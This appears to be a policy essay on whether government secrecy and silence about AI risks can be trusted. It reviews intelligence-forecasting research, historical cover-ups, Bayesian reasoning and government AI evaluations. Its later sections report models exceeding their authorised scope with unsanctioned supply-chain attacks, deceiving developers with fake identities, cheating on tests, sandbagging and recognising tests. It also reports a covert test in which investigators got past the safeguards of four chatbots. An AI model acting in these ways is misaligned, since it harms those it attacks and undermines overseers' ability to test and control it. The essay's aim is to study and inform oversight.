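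The research consultancy Arb had already criticised the claim. technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, attributed part of the gap to the formula that combined the volunteers' answers. It gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the average closer to 0% or 100%. Goldstein's team also picked it out afterwards as the best of about twenty, though several others were almost as accurate. The volunteers' advantage depended heavily on how the researchers combined their forecasts:

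| Volunteers' forecasts, combined by | Result against the analysts' prediction market |
|---|---|
| The best formula | 34.7% more accurate |
| A prediction market of their own | About equally accurate |
| A plain average | Notably less accurate |

So the study does not show that amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%. But when both groups used a market, those with secret access did no better than those without it, which is still a problem for the argument that governments can be relied on. Other factors may explain this result. The analysts' market seems to have had little trading, which makes prices less accurate, and a reader of the review objected that specialists on one region may have been betting on questions about another. The questions also had to be ones that volunteers without clearances could tackle, so they probably left out many on which secret information would have helped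 most.

The strongest evidence in the analysts' favour comes from a Canadian intelligence unit. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that the unit had made between March 2005 and December 2011, each with a probability attached. They had experts establish what had happened and then calculated a Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast, for example, scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

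The unit scored 0.074. It would have scored 0.240 if its analysts had given every event the same probability, equal to the share of all events that occurred. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling what would happen from what would not. The analysts' main fault was expressing less certainty than their record justified, especially on hard or important questions. The score excludes about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because they had no clear outcome, but including them worsened it only to 0.090.

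This is an impressive record, but Mandel and Barnes did not give the same questions to people without secret access, so nobody knows how much the secret information helped. Some of the forecasts may have been easy. In one of their examples, an analyst thought it very unlikely that either of two countries would launch an offensive war within six months, and a careful newspaper reader might have said the same.

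In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found much worse judgement among 1,894 national security officials from more than forty countries, most of them taking courses at military colleges. The officials made 63,130 estimates of how likely statements were to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain about everything. They were about as overconfident as members of the public who took the same surveys online. But Friedman was testing intuition with quick survey questions, while the Canadian analysts had written considered reports for policymakers. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence, which also suggests that good habits matter a great deal.

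The officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning they accepted too many untrue claims. Friedman connects this with the habit of exaggerating foreign threats. With AI, the same tendency could make officials too alarmed, but it could also make them too quick to accept that a company's safeguards work.

*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) came closer to testing whether intelligence reports help their readers. It compared readers' own probabilities with those the reports implied, and found that reading the reports did not, on average, make the readers more accurate. The readers were analysts themselves, who may already have known much of the content, and the study covered only 99 forecasts.

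Almost all of this research concerns politics and war. For AI, one group of researchers suggested, with only 40% confidence, that knowledge of machine learning might be more useful than general forecasting skill. If they are right, officials who want to know what next year's models will do should ask the people who build them, most of whom have no access to state secrets.

### How secrecy can harm judgement

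Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic warning about how secret information affects the people who read it. In late 1968, before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, he spoke to Henry Kissinger, who was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg had held clearances above top secret and knew that Kissinger would soon receive many of them. According to Ellsberg's memoir, he told Kissinger that he would first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having written about these subjects without the information, and within weeks would think everyone else a fool for lacking it. Kissinger would then find it hard to learn from anyone without the clearances, because he would keep wondering what they would say if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg also warned that it might take him years to notice how often the secret information was wrong.

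This is one man's recollection, but the effect he describes is plausible and would be especially harmful with AI. If an academic or a company engineer told a minister that a model was dangerous, the minister could assume that this person would change their mind after reading the classified briefing. But the briefing might be wrong, or might repeat what another company had told the government.

Experiments give some support to Ellsberg's view. Travers and colleagues found in *The Secrecy Heuristic* that people give secret information more weight than public information and assume it is better. Members of the public can make the same assumption about officials' evidence on AI, which they have never seen, because its secrecy makes it easier to imagine that it must be good.

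Secrecy can also keep information from other officials. In 1997 a commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, called secrecy the ultimate form of regulation because citizens do not know they are being regulated. Moynihan's favourite example was Venona, the American project to decode Soviet messages, which had identified real Soviet spies. He argued that the army never told President Truman about it, so Truman lacked the best evidence while the country argued bitterly over who was a traitor. Historians disagree about how much Truman knew.

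Hathaway argues in *Secrecy's End* that the US government keeps far too much secret. More than four million Americans held security clearances in 2019. She cites estimates, given at a congressional hearing, that 50 to 90% of classified material is mislabelled. Michael Hayden, who led both the NSA and the CIA, once complained of getting a "Merry Christmas" email marked top secret. Hathaway thinks secrecy may do the most harm to the government's own decisions, by making it harder for officials to work with outsiders and with each other.

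Some secrets are worse than others in this respect. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow if people know that officials are withholding something, and deep if they don't know there is anything to withhold. For example, photographs of detainees are a shallow secret if the public knows an agency is withholding them, and a deep one if nobody outside the agency suspects they exist. Most secrets fall between these extremes, depending on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

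The White House's unpublished framework for testing AI models is a fairly shallow secret, because journalists know it exists and can keep asking for it. An alarming test on a model the public had never heard of would be a deep secret, because nobody could demand the result or offer to check the method. Deep secrets, as Pozen defines them, are also kept by small groups of officials in similar positions, who may all share the same blind spot. He accepts that there are good arguments for government secrecy in general, but finds deep secrets much harder to justify.

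### What officials can check only in secret

Defenders of official secrecy can reply that some facts about AI can only be checked in secret. If a model gives detailed advice on building a nuclear weapon, somebody has to compare the advice with secret weapon designs to find out whether it would work, and a public report of which parts were right would help anyone trying to build a bomb. For similar reasons, only officials can let a model attack a classified network, as the NSA did with Mythos. No responsible government would show outsiders all the evidence in such cases.

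This reply is strong enough to justify giving real weight to what officials find in such tests. The tests are more like the cryptography case than the Iraq case, because the tester can run the attack and see whether it works. The reply is much less persuasive when officials have to judge whether a model will ignore its instructions once thousands of companies are using it, or how capable its successor will be. Weapon designs and intercepted messages don't answer those questions, and a wider group of critics would probably improve the forecasts.

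Officials can also keep the details secret without hiding everything else. Pozen discusses several remedies, including rules that make agencies disclose that a secret exists, consultation with Congress, and stronger checks inside the executive branch. An agency could announce that it had tested a particular model for nuclear knowledge, say who had reviewed the test, and give the overall verdict without revealing any designs. The Canadian forecasts are a useful precedent, since outsiders can now read how six years of intelligence judgements turned out, with examples that leave out the sensitive details.

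## What does it show if a government says nothing?

Most people will never see the results of secret tests of AI models, so they have to judge the danger by what the government does. Inaction is reassuring only to the extent that the government would probably have acted if the danger had been real.

People often infer from a lack of news that something hasn't happened, and they are often right. Goldberg's *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* gives the example of a fan who worries that a team will trade its star player, hears nothing and concludes that it hasn't. This is sensible, because reporters would find out about a trade and publish it at once. But a friend of Goldberg's refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, because he thought he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the press had paid relatively little attention.

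The fact that nobody has seen something is not evidence that it is absent if nobody could have seen it anyway. Bertrand Russell gave the example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Similarly, if no official has tested a model, a government's silence is not evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

### How reassuring is inaction?

Bayes' rule combines how likely the danger seemed beforehand with the strength of the evidence from the government's inaction. That strength depends on how often the government would do nothing if the danger were real, compared with how often it would do nothing if the system were safe. If the two rates are equal, inaction should not change anyone's mind. The less often the government would do nothing about a real danger, the more reassuring its inaction is.

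As a formula:

odds of danger after inaction = odds of danger before × P(no action | danger) ÷ P(no action | safe)

The odds of danger are the chance that the system is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe, so a 10% chance of danger gives odds of 1 to 9. P(no action | danger) is the probability that the government does nothing if the system is dangerous.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, so the prior chance of danger is 10%. The government leaves 98% of the safe systems alone, which is 882 of 900. To stop a dangerous system, it has to get through all five steps, from access to a timely decision, and each step succeeds 80% of the time. All five succeed 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the government stops 33 dangerous systems and leaves 67 alone. In total it leaves 949 systems alone, and 67 of them are dangerous,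 so government silence lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 7%.

So if the government doesn't act, the estimated chance that the system is dangerous falls only from 10% to 7%, even though the government is fairly good at every step. If the government acted on 95% of dangerous systems, its inaction would lower the estimate to about 0.6%, but to reach 95% it would have to succeed at each step about 99% of the time.

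| How often the government acts on a dangerous system | Chance of danger after inaction |
|---|---|
| Never | About 10% |
| 33% of the time | About 7% |
| 80% of the time | About 2% |
| 95% of the time | About 0.6% |

Action is much stronger evidence than inaction in this example. The government acts on 51 systems, 33 of them dangerous, so learning that it has acted on a system raises the probability that the system is dangerous from 10% to about 65%. It is therefore reasonable to take an official warning very seriously but be only slightly reassured when there isn't one.

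The 33% assumes that success at one step makes success at another neither more nor less likely. In practice the steps are probably correlated. A government that hires good testers may also have ministers who listen to them. If the five steps always succeeded or failed together, the government would act on 80% of dangerous systems, and inaction would lower the estimated chance of danger to about 2%. But success at one step can also make success at another less likely. A company may show officials more if they promise to tell few people, which can make a warning less likely to reach a minister. In the worst case, at least one step would fail every time, and inaction would not lower the estimate at all.

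If two governments did nothing and their chances of missing a danger were independent, the chance of danger in the example would fall to about 5%. But if both depend on the same company for access to the model, they may well miss the same danger, so the second government's inaction adds little evidence that the model is safe.

### When officials have a reason to keep quiet

A government's refusal to answer a question can be a bad sign, though it is different from taking no action. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) explain why in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*. A politician who wants the public to believe a claim, but would be punished for lying, would make the claim if it were true. Silence therefore suggests that the politician thinks it is false. If nobody punishes false statements, the politician will make the claim whether or not it is true, so hearing it tells the public very little.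 Silence is also weak evidence when the politician knows nothing about the subject.

In their main experiment, 325 British participants read about a politician who ignored a question about tax reforms after senior officials had privately received an expert report on the results. When the question was whether the reforms had made the country richer, participants inferred from the silence that they had not. They drew stronger conclusions when the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member with no role in finance, and when the question came in parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than from a journalist in the street. Young and colleagues measured what people infer from silence, so their results don't establish that those inferences are usually right. But the same reasoning applies to a minister who wants the AI industry to grow and won't say under oath what the government's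 tests found.

Officials may also have reasons to keep quiet that the public can't see. They may fear that a warning would cause panic or that its details would help an enemy. They may want to protect an industry, or think the evidence is still too unsettled to justify alarming anyone. All of these motives make officials less likely to act visibly on a danger, and can lead them either to say nothing or to reassure the public.

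### British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in British cattle in 1986. According to a speech in Hansard (2001), the record of debates in Parliament, ministers knew from 24 February 1988 that civil servants were concerned BSE might affect human health, but the public did not hear of these concerns. In 1989 a group of scientific advisers judged the risk to people remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

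In May 1990 news broke that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE might spread to other species through food. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera, and the government's chief medical officer announced that British beef was safe for everyone to eat. The next chief medical officer repeated the assurance in 1993. In December 1995 the prime minister, John Major, told Parliament that there was no scientific evidence that people could catch BSE. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that the most likely cause was BSE. The new disease eventually killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

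The lack of human cases had never been very reassuring, because the disease takes years to produce symptoms. In 1990 there would have been few or no recognisable cases whether or not beef was dangerous. It was true that there was no evidence of harm, but many people took this as evidence that beef was safe.

The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, published its report in October 2000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, the inquiry found that the government had not deliberately lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake and often had little basis in fact. The newspaper said the government had wanted to prevent panic among consumers and protect beef exports. The evidence for the economic motive is mixed, since the inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) rejected the charge that the agriculture ministry had a policy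 of favouring farmers over consumers.

Many officials seem to have believed what they told the public. The Independent quotes the report as saying that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", even though many of them could see the risk. The inquiry also found that advisers had repeatedly watered down their assessments to avoid causing alarm. A sincere mistake is harder for the public to detect than a lie, because there is no secret proof of danger for a journalist to find.

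In 1988 the government banned the feed that was spreading BSE among cattle, and in 1989 it banned the riskiest parts of cattle from human food. These were sensible measures, but the BSE Inquiry found that officials had not told the people enforcing them that human lives might be at risk. So the reassurance probably weakened the government's own precautions.

### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The US Atomic Energy Commission had more direct evidence of danger than British officials did. It exploded about 100 nuclear weapons in the open air in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, and the wind carried radioactive fallout over towns and farms. In May 1953 a test called Harry dropped so much fallout on St George, Utah, that the commission told residents to stay indoors.

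Less than two years later, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955) thanked people living near the site for being "active participants in the Nation's atomic test program" and promised that the commission would fire no shot without "adequate assurance of public safety". In the booklet's letter to residents, the commission also explained that the country had to keep its atomic strength at its peak, and that the Nevada tests gained it time. The commission needed to carry out the tests that it told people were safe.

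Lewis Strauss (1955), the commission's chairman, released a statement and a report on fallout that February. According to the report, the average American had received about as much radiation from all nuclear tests so far as from a chest X-ray. But a national average was little help to a family in St George, or to a child drinking milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published a study of radioactive iodine from the tests. The iodine had reached people across the country, mainly through milk. Estimates based on that study put the number of resulting thyroid cancers between about 11,000 and 212,000.

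Congress later criticised the commission's conduct. Good's *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs* quotes a 1980 congressional report that found the government had been "aware" that the tests posed health hazards to people downwind, yet "failed to provide adequate protection". The report also said residents did not know about the government's evidence that fallout was causing harm. In 1990 Congress apologised and set up a compensation scheme.

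Secrecy also played a part. A hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954 spread dangerous fallout over thousands of square miles, but the commission did not publish the fallout pattern until Strauss's statement eleven months later. Fallout contains clues to a bomb's design, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, working in London, used Japanese measurements to work out independently how this bomb got much of its energy. So officials could honestly argue that facts people needed to protect themselves would also help the Soviet Union.

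Part of the science was also unsettled. When the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1957), which oversaw the commission for Congress, held open hearings on fallout, scientists disagreed about whether small doses of radiation were harmless or every dose did some damage. An official who believed small doses were harmless could sincerely play down the risk to the country as a whole. That belief is a much weaker excuse for not telling people in the path of a fallout cloud what the government knew.

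### When the officials are right

These two cases are famous because the reassurances turned out badly. Nobody holds a public inquiry into a danger that never existed, so a list of scandals makes official silence look worse than it is. Officials who investigate carefully and find nothing ought to take no action, but from outside they look the same as officials who are hiding something. If an agency announced every unconfirmed worry, people would soon ignore its warnings.

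Outsiders can also raise false alarms, and these can do serious harm. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper suggesting a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella. Officials correctly said that the vaccine was safe. But in England the share of two-year-olds who had received it fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, and measles later returned. Some parents probably distrusted the government about health because of BSE.

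So it would be a mistake to treat an official denial as proof of a cover-up. In the worked example, inaction still slightly lowers the chance that the system is dangerous. It would raise that chance only if the government were more likely to do nothing about a dangerous system than about a safe one, which would take an unusual motive.

### How to tell the two kinds of silence apart

On MMR, the public had evidence beyond the officials' word. Danish researchers, for example, compared more than 500,000 children and reported in 2002 that those who had received the vaccine were no more likely to have autism than those who had not. If the vaccine had been a common cause of autism, the researchers would very probably have found it in a comparison that large. In 1990, British officials had no comparable evidence on the safety of beef.

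Published test results would do the same for AI. Suppose a test detects a dangerous system 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 2% of the time. If the government publishes a clean result, the chance of danger in the example falls from 10% to about 2%, whereas inaction alone lowers it only to 7%. The public no longer has to guess whether officials had access to the model or whether a warning never reached a minister. But readers would need to know what the testers looked for and how hard they tried, since a weak test would produce a clean result whether or not the system was dangerous.

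A government could also say in advance what would make it act. It might announce that it will restrict any model that can break into a power station's control systems without human help. If it tests a model, publishes the result and does nothing, outsiders can check whether the model was below the threshold or the government broke its word. Without a threshold, officials can decide after each test that the result wasn't bad enough to act on, and nobody outside will know if they lowered their standards.

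Some results have to stay secret, but an agency can still state regularly, with penalties for lying, that no model it tested has crossed the threshold. If it didn't make the statement one month, people would have good reason to ask why. A missing statement is informative only if the agency normally makes one. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments of models, so the absence of a bad assessment is no longer evidence about whether a particular model is safe.

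## Can government testers recognise a dangerous model?

Government testers have found dangerous abilities in several leading AI models, sometimes before the models were available to the public. They are much worse at showing that a model is safe, as UK AISI admits in its reports.

### How an evaluation works

What testers can find out about a model depends on the kind of access they get, which is mostly up to the company.

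| What the testers get | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| The public product, like any customer | Whether a determined user can get dangerous help from it today |
| An unreleased version | What the model does, early enough to warn people before its release |
| A version with the safeguards off | What the model can do when nothing blocks it |
| The model's written reasoning | Why it took a step, and whether it suspected a test |
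| The model's internal workings | Whether it has an ability that it doesn't display |

Companies usually protect a model with classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests and block them. An attacker might get past a classifier or steal the model, so UK AISI has run several of its tests with the classifiers off. OpenAI said one set of these tests was run this way "to measure underlying capability".

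Next, the testers choose tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. This is easy to score, because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI uses 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. Each task covers only a few skills, but a real attack can take dozens of steps on several machines. So UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

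The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. Models often do better when they can use more tokens, the short chunks of text they read and write. UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier flag challenges, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on its ranges. The results of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws, kept improving up to the 100 million limit. A tester with a much lower token limit could have given the same model a lower score.

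Testers judge how much a model's success matters by comparing it with what people can do. For a network attack, they can ask how long a human expert would need. For advice on weapons, it is more useful to measure what researchers call uplift, or how much the model adds to what a person could manage with a search engine. Measuring uplift properly is slower and more expensive because it requires a comparison group who attempt the task without the model.

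The last step is to report the results, and a score means little unless readers also know which version of the model the testers had, whether its safeguards were on, how large the budget was and how many attempts it made.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

The Last Ones is a simulated company network that UK AISI uses to test AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from initial scouting to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

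OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon caught up, finishing the range in 2 of 10 attempts at first and in 3 of 10 in testing that UK AISI reported later. By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment.

Both ranges were fairly easy targets. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route in, and nobody was defending the range. UK AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and that it needed harder ranges to find out.

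The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route to a solution. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it.

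| Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later testing | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

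Ten attempts are too few to detect small differences, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But 23 successes out of 23 on Zero Energy is very unlikely to be luck, especially as GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The testers gave many caveats, listed in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). They had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, and one of Windows' stronger defences was off for technical reasons. Unlike most companies' networks, it had no cloud services or real users. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the result a significant step up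 but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

These caveats limit what we can conclude about real networks, but the range still clearly distinguished the newer models from the older one. So government testers can recognise this ability when a company lets them look for it. They are worse at predicting when it will appear. Some of the best-informed officials expected no 2026 model to beat Zero Energy, but at least one did.

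### Attacks that nobody ordered

On the ranges, the models attacked because the testers told them to. A model can also be dangerous because it attacks targets nobody has authorised. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this behaviour before the model's public release.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity exercise with its cyber classifiers off. The testers recorded whether it went beyond the permitted targets, looking particularly for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people then install. Other language models simulated everything the model interacted with, so it could not harm a real system.

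According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply chain attack 29.2% of the time. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 6.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The testers learned this only because they could read the reasoning. They also rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

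This is a good example of testers recognising a danger early, although the public heard about it later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and UK AISI published its findings on 28 September. The release wasn't necessarily reckless, since OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. UK AISI thought companies might also need to confine and monitor the model, and warned that these measures could become less reliable as models improve.

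The testers also drew on incidents from earlier in the year, when AI agents had attacked outside systems during tests, and found them a valuable guide to what a new model might do. But they can't design a test around a kind of misbehaviour that no model has yet shown, and UK AISI called spotting such failures "an urgent and open technical question".

### A covert test of four public chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help somebody plan an attack. It did not tell the companies that a government office was testing their chatbots.

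MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO chose four chatbots using survey and web-traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a scenario in which a bomb causes mass casualties and two to an attack on the electricity grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that all four supplied usable information in less than 12 hours. Each chatbot's safeguards responded, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them every time. GAO did not disclose its prompts or which chatbot produced which plan.

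The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh as saying the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them".

Anthropic raised the serious objection that GAO had no comparison group and so had not measured uplift. GAO itself said that the information wasn't new, and that the chatbots' contribution was to assemble it in hours instead of weeks or months. Nobody can check that estimate without people doing the same task unaided. The investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for ranking the chatbots.

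One successful attempt to get round a safeguard is enough to show that it can fail. The test is therefore good evidence that people could get round the safeguards on all four chatbots in spring 2026, but weaker evidence about how much more dangerous those people would become. OpenAI correctly pointed out that ChatGPT had refused many of the requests or offered safer answers, but its safeguards still failed on others.

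A covert test has a clear advantage over UK AISI's evaluations because it needs no company's permission, and a company can't prepare for a test it doesn't know about. But it can cover only products already on sale, and it may be slow. GAO's audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026 (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). By the time the public could read the results, all four companies said their products had improved.

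### How gaps in the tests hide a danger

Testers can't run every possible test, so some dangers get more tests than others. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled the consequences mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*.

The paper measures danger on a single scale, y, which runs from 0 to 10 in its examples. An AI system has a true level of danger that the testers don't know. Each test checks for danger at a particular level, and the testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects it. Tests aimed above the true level find nothing, because the system doesn't have the abilities they check for. The test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level y, and it is high where there are many good tests.

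Suppose officials want to know when a system passes a danger threshold. The chance that they miss it is:

P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), with the integral running from the threshold to the true level

The chance of a miss falls as the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level rises.

Suppose the threshold is 5 and the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level. If the true level is 7, the total is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the chance of a miss is e⁻¹, or 37%. If the true level is 10, the total is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the chance of a miss falls to 8%. But if the testers ran out of time to write hard tests, the sensitivity might drop to 0.1 above level 6. The total for a system at level 10 would then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss would rise to 41%.

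| True level of danger | Chance of a miss, even testing | Chance of a miss, few tests above level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61% | 61% |
| 7 | 37% | 55% |
| 8 | 22% | 50% |
| 10 | 8% | 41% |

The last row matches two of the paper's scenarios, where the chance of missing the threshold rises from just under 10% to about 40%. The testers' average estimate of a level-10 system's danger also falls, from about 8 with even testing to about 5.4 with few hard tests, so a system at the top of the scale seems to have barely passed the threshold.

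Weak tests also delay detection. If danger rises by one level per period, testers with a uniform sensitivity of 0.5 take about 1.5 periods on average to notice that a system has passed the threshold, assuming they notice at all. With four times the sensitivity, they take about half a period. But if all the effort goes into the hardest tests, nobody sees the danger building up. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing severe tests with tests near the current estimate of what systems can do.

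The numbers are illustrative, and the paper's model is much simpler than real testing. Danger doesn't fall on a single scale, since a system may be good at hacking and useless at biology. The paper also leaves out false alarms, and real sensitivities would be hard to measure. But the basic problem does arise in practice: once GPT-6.2 Astra had solved UK AISI's hardest range 12 times out of 12, testers could no longer use that range to find out how much further its abilities went.

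### Why finding nothing proves little

When a model breaks into a simulated network, testers learn that it can do so under those conditions. They learn less from a failure, because the model may lack the ability or may have needed more tokens, better tools or a different prompt.

For example, when Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower range in April, UK AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office-computer parts. The newer version later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A minister who had taken the first result to mean that the model couldn't attack industrial systems would have been misled.

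Even the models' successes on Zero Energy set only a lower limit on their capabilities, which UK AISI said probably exceeded what it had reported. It hadn't measured how much the models could help a human attacker, and a person guiding them might have got further.

Testers respond by trying harder to draw out what a model can do. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing changes how capable AI agents appear in tests and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. A government could therefore report quite different levels of danger for the same model, depending on how much computing it allowed in its tests.

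Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a UK AISI study used shortcuts or forbidden actions in its cyber tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A model that completes a task by cheating hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure, although its willingness to break the rules may be worrying in itself. The score alone doesn't show whether the model cheated, so testers have to read transcripts of what it did. UK AISI has published a tool, Transect, that helps them pick out the parts worth investigating.

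### Models that can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. A model might realise it is being tested because a supposed company has no history, or because a colleague's replies arrive too quickly. It could then behave better than it would in real use, or sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it can so that testers underestimate it. More attempts and bigger budgets don't solve this, because the model may recognise every attempt as a test.

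UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its study of GPT-6 Astra. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might behave well because it expects to be graded, or attack more freely because no real person would suffer. The rate of unauthorised attacks in real use could therefore be higher or lower than 29.2%. UK AISI concluded from the transcripts and the earlier incidents only that it was "possible" the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

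OpenAI, the model's developer, gave a similar warning on 9 September. It added to the model's system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to consider its findings on evaluation awareness too. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded. Reading that reasoning helps testers detect evaluation awareness only if the model writes it down.

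Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Staff had taken steps to conceal the agent's location from it, but it still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Testers can make the environment more realistic, but this carries risks. UK AISI gave agents live internet access in some cyber tests, partly to bring conditions closer to those a human attacker would face, and some agents took action against real people and organisations. Testers can also look for sandbagging directly. UK AISI compared ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may be hiding something and another tries to tell which ones are. A covert test like GAO's is harder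 for a model to recognise because the investigators use the same product as everyone else.

### Little time, and models that keep changing

Testers may have only a short time with a model before its release. Bova and colleagues wrote in 2024 that leading companies typically gave outside evaluators limited time, which they blamed on competition to release first. Longer tasks make the problem worse. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 11 runs one after another would take nearly three weeks. Testers can run many copies at once, and UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once further runs would add little. But a range can take five months to build, so testers have to guess well before a launch which dangers to prepare for.

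The model may also change after the test. Mythos Preview went from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 on The Last Ones without any new model release, and UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. A company can improve a model's safeguards too. OpenAI said that when it tried GAO's requests on the newer GPT-6 Astra, the model refused the prompts behind three responses that had broken OpenAI's policies. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the check itself, on prompts it had already seen.

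So testers need to test models again after release. UK AISI did this with Mythos Preview, and a government could repeat a covert test every few months on whatever version the public is using. But no one, including GAO, can covertly test a model in internal deployment, where the company's own staff are the only users.

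## Do governments have the staff, money and legal powers to look?

To examine a model inside a company, officials need people who can test it, money to pay them, and either the company's consent or the legal power to require access. CAISI and UK AISI can get access only with the company's consent. The EU AI Office can legally require it, but mainly for models that companies sell in Europe.

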